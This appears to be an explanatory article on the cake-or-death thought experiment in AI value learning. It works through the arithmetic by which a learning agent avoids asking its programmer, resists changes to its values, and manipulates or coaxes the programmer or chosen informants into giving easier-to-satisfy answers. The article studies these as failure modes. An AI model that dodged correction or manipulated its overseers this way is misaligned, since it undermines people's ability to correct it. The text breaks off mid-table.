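# The cake-or-death thought experiment: how a value-learning AI can force its own answers

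## The example and the kind of agent it describes

The cake-or-death problem is a thought experiment in AI safety about a machine that learns what its goals should be while it is already acting on them. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described it in *Cake, or death!*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong. In the thought experiment, an AI does not know whether it should bake cakes for people or kill them, and it gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can either bake one cake or kill three people. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which is right. Asking carries no penalty, and the answer will remove all of the AI's doubt.

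Anyone would want the AI to ask, but Armstrong showed that some natural ways of programming it lead it to avoid asking, or to try to get whichever answer is easier to act on. The arithmetic would be the same for any two goals, as long as the AI can satisfy one three times as well as the other and knows this before it decides whether to ask.

### Why build an agent that learns its values

The obvious alternative is to write the goal into the machine from the start. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares gives the main reason to doubt that this would work. A superintelligent machine would do what it was programmed to do, and its programmers' formal specification might fit their intentions poorly. Much simpler programs have the same problem. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020)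 compare specifying a goal to designing the scoring system for a game. The designer starts with a simple score that seems to match what the user wants. The program finds an easy way to score highly without doing the job, the designer patches the score, and the cycle repeats.

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed "value learners" as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Dewey argued that the goal of such a program is the reward, which is not a human goal, so a very capable one would often work against people. A value learner starts without a known goal. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about the right goal, and the agent works the goal out from that evidence and pursues it. In the cake-or-death example, the evidence is the programmer's answer.

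Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, likens value learning to the way children learn values, and notes that it leaves programmers some room to give feedback and correct mistakes. An awkward feature of the scheme is that the AI, like a child learning right from wrong, must already want things. An agent with no values would have no motive to do anything, including learn. The agent therefore needs interim values to act on until it learns more. In the example, these are a half-and-half mixture of the two candidates.

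A designer could try to finish teaching the agent before letting it act. According to Armstrong and colleagues, learning a goal and pursuing it usually happen at different stages. The cake-or-death agent does both at once, which makes learning a value unlike learning a fact. The agent already has values while it is being taught, and those values can affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to tamper with the teaching. Armstrong calls this tampering motivated value selection. He wrote in the 2014 post *Proper value learning through indifference* that values that shift too easily are hardly values at all, so making the agent's values very pliable would be a poor remedy.

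### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent that follows the rule prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The example has two candidate functions, u_c, which gives one point for each cake, and u_d, which gives one point for each death. An outcome with one cake and no deaths scores 1 under u_c and 0 under u_d, while one with three deaths and no cake scores 0 under u_c and 3 under u_d.

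Most actions have uncertain results, so the agent also needs a way to score an action before knowing its result. The standard score is expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If an oven produces two cakes half the time and none the other half, its expected utility under u_c is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as for an oven that always produces one cake.

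The cake-or-death agent is also uncertain about which utility function to use, and it handles this uncertainty in the same way. By its interim values, one cake is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

That sum depends on a point under u_c being worth the same as a point under u_d, which the example stipulates. If u_d gave only a third of a point per death, one cake and three deaths would tie at 0.5 each, and the agent would have no preference between them. Combining the scores from rival moral views is a hard problem in itself, and Dewey counted it among the challenges of the whole approach in a 2012 post on "value loading", another name for value learning.

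### The decision rule

Armstrong's rule puts both kinds of uncertainty into one formula. The agent chooses the action *a* that makes the following quantity as large as possible, where Σ means "add up over":

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]

- *a* is an action open to the agent. Here there are two, "ask" and "don't ask".
- *e* is the evidence that the agent has seen so far.
- *w* is a world, meaning a full account of what happens. It includes whether the agent asks, what the programmer answers and what the agent goes on to make.
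- P(w | e, a) is the probability that the agent is in world *w*, given the evidence *e* and given that it takes action *a*.
- *u* is one of the candidate utility functions, and u(w) is the number that it gives to world *w*.
- C(u) stands for "*u* is correct", and P(C(u) | w) is the probability that *u* is correct, given that the agent is in world *w*.

The inner sum in the formula gives the worth of a single world. The agent scores the world by each candidate, weights each score by the probability that the candidate is correct in that world, and adds the results. For the outer sum, it weights the worth of each world by how probable that world is if it takes action *a*, and adds again. The agent chooses the action with the largest total.

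Estimating P(w | e, a) is mostly ordinary prediction, which AI researchers had long studied. But Dewey pointed out that a world includes the agent's own later actions, which depend on how good its options look to it at the time. The agent therefore has to predict its own actions, much as a chess player judges a move by the moves that will follow it. In the cake-or-death example, it has only one later decision to predict, the one that follows the question.

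The learning rule defines what "correct" means in C(u), so the term is not necessarily a claim about ethics. Dewey gives the simplest case, an AI that trusts its programmers completely. If *u* ranks cake above death, then P(C(u) | w) is 1 in a world where the programmers have said that cake is better, and 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. Other rules can be less absolute. *Cake, or death!* describes an agent that becomes 99% certain that murder is bad because every programmer it asks says so. Armstrong also allows for rules under which some doubt remains even after the agent has gathered all the morally relevant information.

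None of this assumes that there is a moral truth for the agent to find. A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, might prefer to drop the C and write P(u | w). Armstrong keeps it because an agent could have almost any motivation and could ignore the true morality even if there were one. The formula describes what the agent will treat as correct, not what it ought to treat as correct. That depends heavily on the learning rule. If the rule counts whatever the programmer types, a typo has the same authority as a considered judgement. Dewey left open whether C should assert that a utility function is true, that humans believe it, or something else.

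### The three worlds

With the programmer's answer settling the matter completely, the example has three possible worlds.

| World | What happens | P(C(u_c) \| w) | P(C(u_d) \| w) | What the agent makes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 | The agent asks; the programmer says "cake" | 1 | 0 | One cake |
| w2 | The agent asks; the programmer says "death" | 0 | 1 | Three deaths |
| w3 | The agent does not ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | Three deaths |

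In w1 the agent comes to value only cake, so it bakes the one cake it can. In w2 it comes to value only death, so it kills three people. In w3 it has heard nothing and still has its interim values, under which three deaths are worth 1.5 and one cake is worth 0.5, so it again kills three people. These values give death and cake equal weight, and the agent chooses death because it can kill three people but bake only one cake.

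An agent that has not asked is in w3, not in w1 or w2 without knowing which, because a world in Armstrong's sense contains only what actually happens, and the programmer has not given an answer. The agent can work out the whole table before it decides whether to ask. In the first version of the problem, the only thing it cannot predict is the answer, and it gives "cake" and "death" even odds. In later versions, it can predict the answer too.

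### Where the example came from

The name comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard about how bad the Church of England would be at extremism. In the comments under *Proper value learning through indifference*, two participants gave different accounts of who first applied it to value learning. One suspected that he had coined it as a quick handle for use at a workshop. The other replied that he had come up with it during an old discussion of value loading at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The first then reported what felt like a real memory of inventing it at a fairly recent MIRI workshop, but he granted that the term went back to at least 2012, which favours the second account.

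The 2012 post credited to Dewey, which first appeared on the institute's wiki, gave the decision rule and mentioned a "classical" and a "more advanced" cake-or-death problem without explaining either. A reader asked for a definition. *Cake, or death!* explained the two versions and called them "naive" and "sophisticated", the names still used. In the naive version, the agent judges its future acts by its present values. In the sophisticated version, it can predict how its values will change if it asks, and it takes that into account when choosing what to do.

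In June 2014, Armstrong's *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* added a version that depends on mixed statements, which combine a fact and a value, such as "the right option is the hard one". This version used different numbers from the 2012 post. Two days later, Armstrong proposed a fix in the post about indifference.

Armstrong then treated the problem formally in his 2015 paper, written for a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, organised by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He first defines the sophisticated problem much as he had in 2012, then shows that this definition misses mixed statements and widens it to include them. The wider definition covers what the 2014 post had treated as a separate problem, so the paper has no "ultra-sophisticated" version.

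His 2016 *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* lets the agent choose between asking Happy Harry, who answers "cake", and Gory Gertrude, who answers "death". (A corrigible AI lets people correct it without resisting.) The 2020 paper, which he wrote with three researchers at the AI company DeepMind, drops the killing. Its example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor because the child cannot decide, and banking brings rewards more easily.

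## Why the agent declines to ask

Asking the programmer carries no penalty, so the agent should stay silent only if the decision rule gives "don't ask" a larger total than "ask". Which total is larger depends on how the designers wrote one term in the rule and how well the agent can predict the programmer's answer.

### The naive calculation

The term is P(C(u) | w), the probability that a candidate utility function is correct in a particular world. Armstrong notes that designers often replace it with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that the candidate is correct given the evidence so far and the action the agent is considering. *Cake, or death!* says the first formulation of value loading contained this replacement. The new term does not contain *w*, so it has the same value in every world the action might lead to. The replacement looks harmless because the evidence and the action are what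 the agent has to go on when it decides.

Take the action "ask". The agent does not know what the programmer will say, so if it considers only the fact that it asks, each candidate has a probability of 0.5 of being correct. The naive rule applies these weights in w1, where the programmer has said "cake", and also in w2, where the programmer has said "death". These are the weights in its interim values, so the total for asking works out as follows:

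- In w1 the agent bakes one cake, which scores 0.5.
- In w2 the agent kills three people, which scores 1.5.
- The two worlds are equally likely, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. Armstrong collects the halves at the front and writes 0.25 × (1 + 3) = 1.

If the agent does not ask, it is certain to be in w3, where it kills three people and scores 1.5. That is more than the 1 it would score by asking, so it does not ask.

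The agent would even give something up to avoid asking. If staying silent meant it could kill only two people instead of three, silence would be worth 1, the same as asking, and the agent would have no preference. If the loss were any smaller, it would stay silent.

### Judging later actions by present values

The agent correctly predicts what it will do after each answer, but the naive rule wrongly values the results using the agent's current beliefs about what is right. In w1, the agent will be certain that cake is right and will value the cake at 1, but the rule scores it at 0.5, its value to the agent now. In w2, the agent will value the three deaths at 3, but the rule scores them at 1.5.

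Asking can make the outcome worse by the agent's present values, but never better. If the answer is "death", the agent kills three people, as it would have done without asking. If the answer is "cake", it bakes a cake worth 0.5 when it could have caused deaths worth 1.5.

Armstrong's definition 3.1 says the naive cake-or-death problem occurs when an agent at time *s* uses its current values, V_s, to assess what its future self will do at a later time *t*. It should use V_t, the values it will have then. He adds that this error will generally cause the agent to resist changes to its values.

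The agent declines to ask whenever the alternative to one cake is more than one death, not only when it is three. Suppose the choice is between one cake and *n* deaths, with *n* greater than 1. By the agent's interim values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths are worth n/2, so asking is worth their average, (1 + n)/4. If the agent stays silent, it will choose death, so silence is worth n/2, which is (n − 1)/4 more than asking. The difference is 0.25 with two deaths and 25 with 101. The two options tie only when *n* is exactly 1, at 0.5 each.

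The naive rule makes the agent avoid learning anything that could lead it away from the option it currently favours. If cake were the easier option, the agent would bake cakes without asking too, so the rule has no bias towards death.

The agent also declines to ask when it is nearly sure of the right answer. Suppose it gives cake a probability of 0.9 and can again make one cake or three deaths. If it stays silent, it bakes the cake, which is worth 0.9. If it asks, it has a 0.9 chance of making a cake worth 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of causing three deaths worth 0.3, for a total of 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84, so it does not ask. Under the naive rule, an answer about values is never worth having, because the agent already plans to do whatever its present values rank highest, and an answer can only change that plan to something they rank lower.

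The error is easy to see with only two goals and three worlds, but Armstrong warns that people can easily make it without realising. He says Dewey's *Learning What to Value* mixes the two forms of the rule because it does not distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent.

### The argument that goals protect themselves

The naive agent's refusal to ask is a special case of a behavior that Omohundro (2007) described in *The Basic AI Drives*. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these drives would lead almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Armstrong draws on this claim when he writes that agents with most values would act to prevent any further change in those values.

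In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) explains that the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise that utility and not some other one. If an arsonist gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, for example, the agent would actively work against its original goal. The argument also applies when the new goal isn't hostile to the old one. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

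Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes the comparison such an agent makes. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It decides by working out which goal would lead to more paperclips, without considering the value of ecosystems, and the answer is almost always to keep wanting paperclips. The naive cake-or-death agent makes the same kind of comparison, except that the goal it protects is a half-and-half mixture. Although the agent is uncertain about its values, it treats this mixture as a settled goal.

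None of this requires an agent to be attached to its goal for its own sake. Omohundro gives cases in which a system would agree to a change. A very poor system might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated military system might prefer partly altered goals to destruction. In both cases the system still judges by its present goals, and accepts the change because the alternative would serve those goals even less. (He also mentions some odder exceptions. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show this to its rivals as a deterrent.)

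If the programmer were certain to switch off the naive cake-or-death agent for not asking, not asking would be worth 0 and asking would still be worth 1, so the agent would ask. But the threat would not make the agent value the answer, and it would still prefer any way of avoiding both the shutdown and the question.

#### When keeping the present goal is the safe choice

For an agent with a fixed goal, judging the future by present values can be a safeguard. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for the situations in which it fails. Their agents can rewrite their own utility functions or policies (rules for choosing actions). They deliberately assumed that an agent can make essentially any modification at any time.

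One example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Its designer wants it to look for good moves, but the AI discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Once it has done this, its only remaining goal is to stop anyone from changing the function back.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. A chess AI that did both would see that the command would end its interest in chess, so it would not use the command.

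The naive cake-or-death agent also meets both conditions. It foresees what it will do after each answer, and it scores the result by its current values. For the chess AI, this prevents a disaster, because its designer wanted it to keep its original goal. But the designers of a value learner want it to replace its starting values with better ones, and the same protection stops the programmer's answer from changing those values.

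#### A dispute about whether rationality requires it

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that rational agents have a reason to keep their goals. They argue that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take the means to any goal it has, because by the time the abandoned goal goes unachieved, the agent no longer has it.

A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and needs to keep that goal to get one.

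The critic's reply seems right for anyone who plans ahead, but the naive agent would refuse to ask whether or not the critic is right. The dispute is about what rationality alone requires, whereas the naive agent's designers have given it a rule that scores its later actions by its present values. One of the paper's authors accepted in the same discussion that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

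### The corrected calculation

Restoring P(C(u) | w) removes the naive problem. The agent now scores each world by the values that it will have in that world.

| World | What the agent makes | Score under the naive rule | Score with P(C(u) \| w) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1: the programmer says "cake" | One cake | 0.5 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 |
| w2: the programmer says "death" | Three deaths | 1.5 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 |
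| w3: the agent does not ask | Three deaths | 1.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

The score for w3 has not changed, because an agent that does not ask keeps its interim values. The scores for w1 and w2 have both doubled. With even odds on the answer, asking now has an expected score of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and not asking has 1.5, so the agent asks.

The gain of 0.5 comes entirely from the possibility, with probability one half, that the programmer will say "cake". In that case, asking leads the agent to make a cake worth 1 instead of causing three deaths worth nothing. If the programmer is going to say "death", the agent does the same thing whether or not it asks. If the agent can cause *n* deaths instead of three, asking is worth (1 + n)/2 and not asking is worth n/2, so the gain is still 0.5 for any *n* of at least 1. Under the naive rule, a larger *n* made the agent more reluctant to ask.

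The correction also removes the apparent conflict with goal preservation. Each world's score now depends only on what happens in that world, so the agent calculates the same score before and after asking. In effect, the agent's goal has always been to make cake if the programmer says "cake" and to cause deaths if the programmer says "death". Hearing the answer tells the agent how to pursue that goal without changing it. Everitt and colleagues accordingly list value learning among the kinds of utility function that fit their framework.

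The table has a weak point, however, because the agent scores w3, in which it never asks and kills three people, above w1, in which it asks and bakes a cake. This does no harm while w1 and w2 are equally likely, because the 3 points in w2 make up for the 1 point in w1. The correct rule gives the agent a reason to ask only while "death" remains a real possibility. Dewey had already noted in *Value loading* that the rule avoids the "classical" problem but remains vulnerable to the "more advanced" one if the agent's actions can change the expected future value of P(C(u)).

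### When the agent can predict the answer

Suppose the agent has worked out from its earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". It might have read the programmer's emails, or learned that people rarely ask for murder. Everything else stays the same, including the agent's even split between cake and death as long as it does not ask.

The world w2 is now impossible, so asking is certain to lead to w1. There the agent will hear "cake", value only cake and bake one, which is worth 1 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 1. Not asking leads to w3 and three deaths, which are still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and kills three people.

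These totals, 1 and 1.5, are the same as in the naive version. The naive agent undervalued the cake it would bake after asking, whereas the sophisticated agent gives that cake its full value of 1 and still calculates a higher total for not asking. It scores every later action by the values it will have at the time, so it no longer makes the kind of error described in definition 3.1.

The problem is the learning rule, which determines P(C(u) | w). *Cake, or death!* explains that the agent's confidence in each candidate changes when it gets an answer, but not when it knows what the answer would be. In w3 the programmer has not spoken, so the probability that cake is correct stays at 0.5, even though the agent is certain what the programmer would have said. One reader of the post objected that a predicted answer should already count as evidence, but this learning rule does not treat it that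 way.

A designer could easily write such a rule by accident. "Treat whatever the programmer says as correct" sounds cautious, since it stops the agent from acting on its own guesses about morality. It also lets the agent avoid any inconvenient answer by not asking, because an answer counts only once the programmer has given it. Armstrong compares this to "plausible deniability" in people. A manager who suspects that the lawyers would forbid a profitable deal might avoid consulting them, and can then say truthfully that nobody forbade it.

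The comparison is imperfect because the manager probably believes that the deal is wrong and wants an excuse, whereas the agent, by its own rule, really is uncertain whether death is wrong until somebody tells it.

Like the chess AI that rewrote its own utility function, the sophisticated agent can gain by having values that are easier to satisfy, although it does so by keeping its current values rather than changing them. A participant in the LessWrong discussion about the timing problem pointed out that an AI has an incentive to give itself very easy goals if it adds up its success at each moment, as judged by its values at that moment. Judging the future by present values removes this incentive but also prevents the agent from learning, as the naive version shows. Simply switching to future values lets the agent learn but brings the incentive back.

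### The first form of definition 3.2

Armstrong's initial definition of the sophisticated problem says that it can happen when an agent "can predictably influence the direction of change in its current values". He expresses this as a condition on some action *a*:

u_s(a) − E(u_t(a)) ≠ 0

Here u_s is the agent's utility function now, at time *s*, and u_t is the one that it will have at a later time *t*. The agent may not know what u_t will be, so the formula uses its expected value, written E. If the two terms differ, the agent expects its values to move in a particular direction. Depending on the sign of the difference, it may try to prevent the change or to bring it about. (With cake as the easier option, an agent that expected to hear "cake" would be eager to ask.)

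In the original example, let *a* be killing three people, which the agent now values at 1.5. If the agent is going to ask and has no idea what the answer will be, there is a 0.5 chance that it will later value the deaths at 0 and a 0.5 chance that it will value them at 3. The expected later value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the difference is zero. The same is true of the cake, which is worth 0.5 now and will be worth either 1 or 0. The agent knows that its values will change a great deal, but it cannot tell in which direction.

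If the agent knows that it will hear "cake", the three deaths are worth 1.5 to it now but will be worth 0 after it asks. The agent can avoid this change by not asking. Learning can therefore completely overturn the agent's values and still be compatible with the definition, provided that the agent cannot foresee the direction of the change.

### Between ignorance and certainty

Armstrong works out only the two extremes, in which the agent either has no idea what the programmer will say or knows for certain. His formula also covers everything in between. Let *q* be the probability that the programmer will say "cake", and keep the interim values at half and half. Asking then leads to one cake worth 1 with probability *q*, and to three deaths worth 3 with probability 1 − q:

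q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q

Not asking is worth 1.5 for any *q*, because the learning rule does not use predictions. Asking is worth 3 − 2*q*, so the agent asks only when *q* is below 0.75.

| Probability that the answer is "cake" | Value of asking | Value of not asking | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Asks |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Asks |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Has no preference |
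| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Stays silent |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Stays silent |

A forecast of the programmer's answer that is right four times out of five is enough to stop the agent from asking. Many people could predict a colleague's answer to a moral question at least that well, so the problem is harder to dismiss as a puzzle about perfect predictors. An agent could also start out willing to ask and become unwilling as it got to know its programmer, without any change in its interim values or its learning rule.

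When *q* is between 0.5 and 0.75, Armstrong's definition applies but the agent still asks. At a *q* of 0.6, for instance, three deaths are worth 1.5 now and have an expected later value of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent can foresee a shift towards cake. It asks anyway because it expects to gain more from the answer than it loses from the shift. This is consistent with the definition, under which the problem *can* happen when the current and expected later values differ. A predictable change in values gives the agent a motive to interfere, but other motives may be stronger.

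The threshold depends on how unequal the two options are. With one cake against *n* deaths, asking is worth *q* + *n*(1 − *q*) and silence is worth *n*/2, so the agent stays silent when *q* is above *n*/(2(*n* − 1)). This threshold is 0.75 for three deaths, about 0.56 for ten and about 0.51 for a hundred, where a slight lean towards "cake" in the forecast is enough. For two deaths it is exactly 1, so even a perfect prediction leaves the agent indifferent. Starting from an even split, the sophisticated agent therefore refuses to ask only when death is more than twice as easy as cake, whereas the naive agent refuses as soon as one option is at all easier than the other.

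An agent may decline to ask even when its interim values favour cake and it is certain that the programmer would say "cake". Suppose it gives cake a probability of 0.6. If it asks, it bakes one cake, worth 1. If it does not ask, baking a cake has an expected value of 0.6 and killing three people has an expected value of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so it kills them without asking. With these payoffs, an agent certain that the answer will be "cake" asks only if its interim values give cake a probability above two thirds.

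## Which values the agent steers toward

So far the agent could only ask or stay silent. Suppose it can also influence the answer, for example by rewording the question or by choosing which of the two informants in *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* to ask, Happy Harry or Gory Gertrude. Its decision rule already implies which answer it will aim for.

### The easiest values win

Once the agent has a definite answer, it acts only on the values specified in that answer. If the answer is a candidate *u*, the agent therefore expects to score M(u), the highest score it can reach under *u*. In the original example, M(u_c) is 1 and M(u_d) is 3, so the agent prefers the answer "death". *Cake, or death!* describes the result as an agent that picks its questions to end up with a utility function that is easier to fulfil.

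M(u) does not depend on whether *u* is right, or even on how likely the agent thinks it is. Suppose the agent gives cake a probability of 0.99. If it doesn't ask, it bakes a cake, which is worth 0.99 to it, because three deaths are worth only 0.03. If it can get the programmer to say "death", it will score 3, just as it would starting from an even split. It therefore prefers that answer even though it doubts that death is right, and its doubts affect only what it does without an answer.

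Staying silent can never be worth more to the agent than the best answer. A silent agent scores each action by a weighted average of the candidates, and no candidate *u* can contribute more than M(u) to that average. In the example, silence is worth 1.5, compared with 1 for "cake" and 3 for "death". The agent that refused to ask chose the second-best option because "cake" was the only answer it could get.

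One reader of *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that introduces the paper by Armstrong and his DeepMind co-authors, objected that giving more points for killing people than for making cake sounds like a bad incentive scheme. The reply there was that a death earns no more points than a cake, but killing is easier, so the agent collects more points over time. According to the same reply, true human values are complex and hard to maximise, while many other values are much easier. If that is right, steering will usually take an agent away from what people want. This generalisation is plausible, but the cake-or-death example cannot establish it, because which goal is easier is one of the example's assumptions.

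The same preference can appear without any questions or answers. Rohin Shah (2020), in the Alignment Newsletter, imagines a robot that learns about a woman, Alice, by watching whether she eats apples or bananas. It infers that she likes whichever fruit she eats. Apples are rigid and easier for the robot to grip, so it can score higher if Alice likes apples. It therefore learns to throw the bananas away. Alice then eats an apple because there is nothing else, and the robot infers that she likes apples.

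In Shah's story Alice prefers apples, so the robot happens to be right, but it would have thrown the bananas away even if she had preferred them. Shah thought that most reward-learning methods then in use could fail this way if their optimisation were powerful enough.

### Paying to hear what it already knows

Armstrong also considers the example in reverse. The agent can now make three cakes or cause one death, and it predicts that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake three cakes and value them at 3. If it doesn't ask, three cakes are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and one death is worth 0.5, so it will still bake the cakes. The agent would therefore give up any amount below 1.5 points in order to ask.

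But the agent bakes three cakes in both cases. It will accept fewer cakes in exchange for an answer that it already knows and that will not change what it does. Suppose asking takes so long that the agent can bake only two cakes afterwards. The agent still values asking at 2 and silence at 1.5, so it asks, and people get two cakes instead of three.

The agent gains more from asking as the answer "cake" becomes more likely, even though information is normally valuable only if it might change a decision, and less valuable the more predictable it is. If the programmer will say "cake" with probability *q*, asking is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, which is 2*q* − 0.5 more than not asking. At even odds the gain is 0.5, and it comes from better decisions, because the answer might be "death" and the agent would then act differently. When the agent is certain the answer will be "cake", the gain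 is 1.5, and it comes entirely from the agent valuing each cake at 1 instead of 0.5.

Armstrong expects such an agent to scheme to get someone to confirm "cake", and he notes that the utility it gives up to do so could include very painful effects on humanity. (Armstrong and colleagues later trained a simple agent that goes out of its way to ask a question of this kind.) A designer could easily miss the fault when cake is the easy option. Unless the lost utility were visible, the designer would see an agent that eagerly consults its programmer and then bakes cakes.

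### What the agent would pay to change the answer

With the original payoffs, the agent can produce one cake or three deaths, and the programmer is going to say "cake". If the agent can change that answer to "death", it has three options.

| What the agent does | What it makes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks honestly and hears "cake" | One cake | 1 |
| Does not ask | Three deaths | 1.5 |
| Turns the answer into "death" | Three deaths | 3 |

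Changing the answer gains the agent 2 points over honest asking, but it would give up at most 1.5 points to do so, because it can always stay silent and changing the answer gains only 1.5 over silence. This limit rises with how much the agent can achieve under the easy values. If it can kill *n* people instead of three, "death" is worth *n* points and silence is worth *n*/2, so the agent would give up as many as *n*/2 points to get the answer "death", which is 50 points when it can kill a hundred people.

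The attempt does not have to be reliable either. If it produces "death" with probability *r* and otherwise leaves the agent with "cake", its expected utility is 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*, which is more than 1.5 whenever *r* is above a quarter. The agent would therefore try a method of persuasion that fails two times out of three, provided that trying it does not itself reduce utility.

#### A choice that every candidate ranks lower

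In this variant, coaxing the programmer into answering "death" always works, but it lowers the score by 0.5 under both candidates, u_c and u_d.

| What the agent does | Score under u_c | Score under u_d | Values it will then have | Score it uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coaxes "death", then kills three | −0.5 | 2.5 | u_d only | 2.5 |
| Kills three without asking | 0 | 3 | Half u_c, half u_d | 1.5 |
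| Asks honestly, then bakes one cake | 1 | 0 | u_c only | 1 |

The agent coaxes because 2.5 is more than 1.5. Yet killing three people without coaxing scores half a point more under both u_c and u_d. The agent misses this because it scores coaxing by u_d alone, but scores killing without coaxing by the mixture of u_c and u_d.

Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty". A plan does this if another plan's worst possible outcome is better than the first plan's best, according to every reward function the agent might learn. (Their paper uses reward functions in place of utility functions.) The loss doesn't depend on bad luck, and the agent can foresee all of it.

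In the paper's example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue, knowing that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father.

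In Shah's more everyday version, a student's best plan is to start her project today, whatever the deadline is. But she does not yet know the deadline, and she can manipulate her teacher into setting a later one. She therefore spends today manipulating the teacher instead of starting the project, which is a bad use of the day for any fixed deadline.

#### The theorem about relabelling

In all these cases the learning process is riggable, meaning the agent's choices can shift what it expects to learn. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent that maximises its expected score never sacrifices reward with certainty if its learning process is unriggable. Suppose every possible outcome of one plan beats every possible outcome of another, under every candidate. Each candidate then has a threshold score that is below all the better plan's outcomes and above all the worse plan's. The average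 threshold, taken over what the agent might learn, depends only on the expected mixture of candidates, which is the same for both plans if the process is unriggable. The better plan's expected score is therefore above the average threshold and the worse plan's is below it, so the agent won't choose the worse plan.

They also proved a result in the other direction. For any riggable process, some relabelling of its rewards leads the agent to make a sacrifice, meaning that it chooses a plan that every candidate reward function ranks below an available alternative. A relabelling keeps the same actions and answers but changes which reward function each answer selects. It must also treat mixtures consistently, so that a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

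The proof constructs the relabelling at the last point where the agent's choice between two actions, A and B, can shift what it expects to learn. Every new reward function gives B exactly one point more than A and gives anything else 0, but the overall level of each function can still vary. The proof sets these levels so that the function the agent expects to have after choosing A gives 1 to A and 2 to B, while the function it expects to have after choosing B gives −1 to A and 0 to B. The agent scores A by the first function and gets 1, and scores B by the second and gets 0, so it chooses A even though every function gives B one more point.

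The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable agent will actually make a sacrifice. If coaxing is free, for example, the cake-or-death agent that coaxes kills three people, as it would have done if it had stayed silent, and loses nothing under either candidate. The relabelled rewards might also be ones that no designer would choose. But the theorem does show that good behaviour with one set of candidate values isn't enough to clear a riggable process, because the same process will misbehave with another set. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that one cannot deduce from an agent's overall reward function whether the process behind it is riggable.

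### Changing the scale

One objection is that the example's scale is arbitrary. *Cake, or death!* calls its candidate functions "normalised", but only in the sense that one gives a point per cake and the other a point per death. A designer could instead scale each candidate so that the best outcome the agent can achieve is worth one point. Three deaths would then be worth one point, or a third of a point each.

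This removes the preference between answers. Hearing either "cake" or "death" is worth 1, and not asking is worth 0.5 whether the agent then produces cake or death. An agent certain of hearing "cake" therefore now asks, and it has no reason to try to change the answer.

The agent still gains half a point from any definite answer, including one it can predict. Suppose it is certain the answer will be "cake", and asking lowers its score by 0.3 under both candidates. Asking is worth 0.7 and staying silent is worth 0.5, so it asks. Baking the cake without asking would have scored 1 under u_c and 0 under u_d, instead of 0.7 and −0.3. This is another sacrifice with certainty, so the process is still riggable after the rescaling.

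The agent is also indifferent to whether an answer is honest. If coaxing the programmer to say "death" is even slightly easier than waiting to hear "cake", the agent will do so and then kill three people.

#### Why the balance does not last

Equal scores depend on the agent's abilities not changing after the designer sets the scale, but the agent may gain skills and resources as it works. The table keeps the rescaled values of one point for a cake and a third of a point for a death, and changes only what the agent can do.

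| What the agent can make | Worth of "cake" | Worth of "death" | Worth of silence | If it predicts "cake" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cake or three deaths | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Asks |
| One cake or six deaths | 1 | 2 | 1 | Has no preference |
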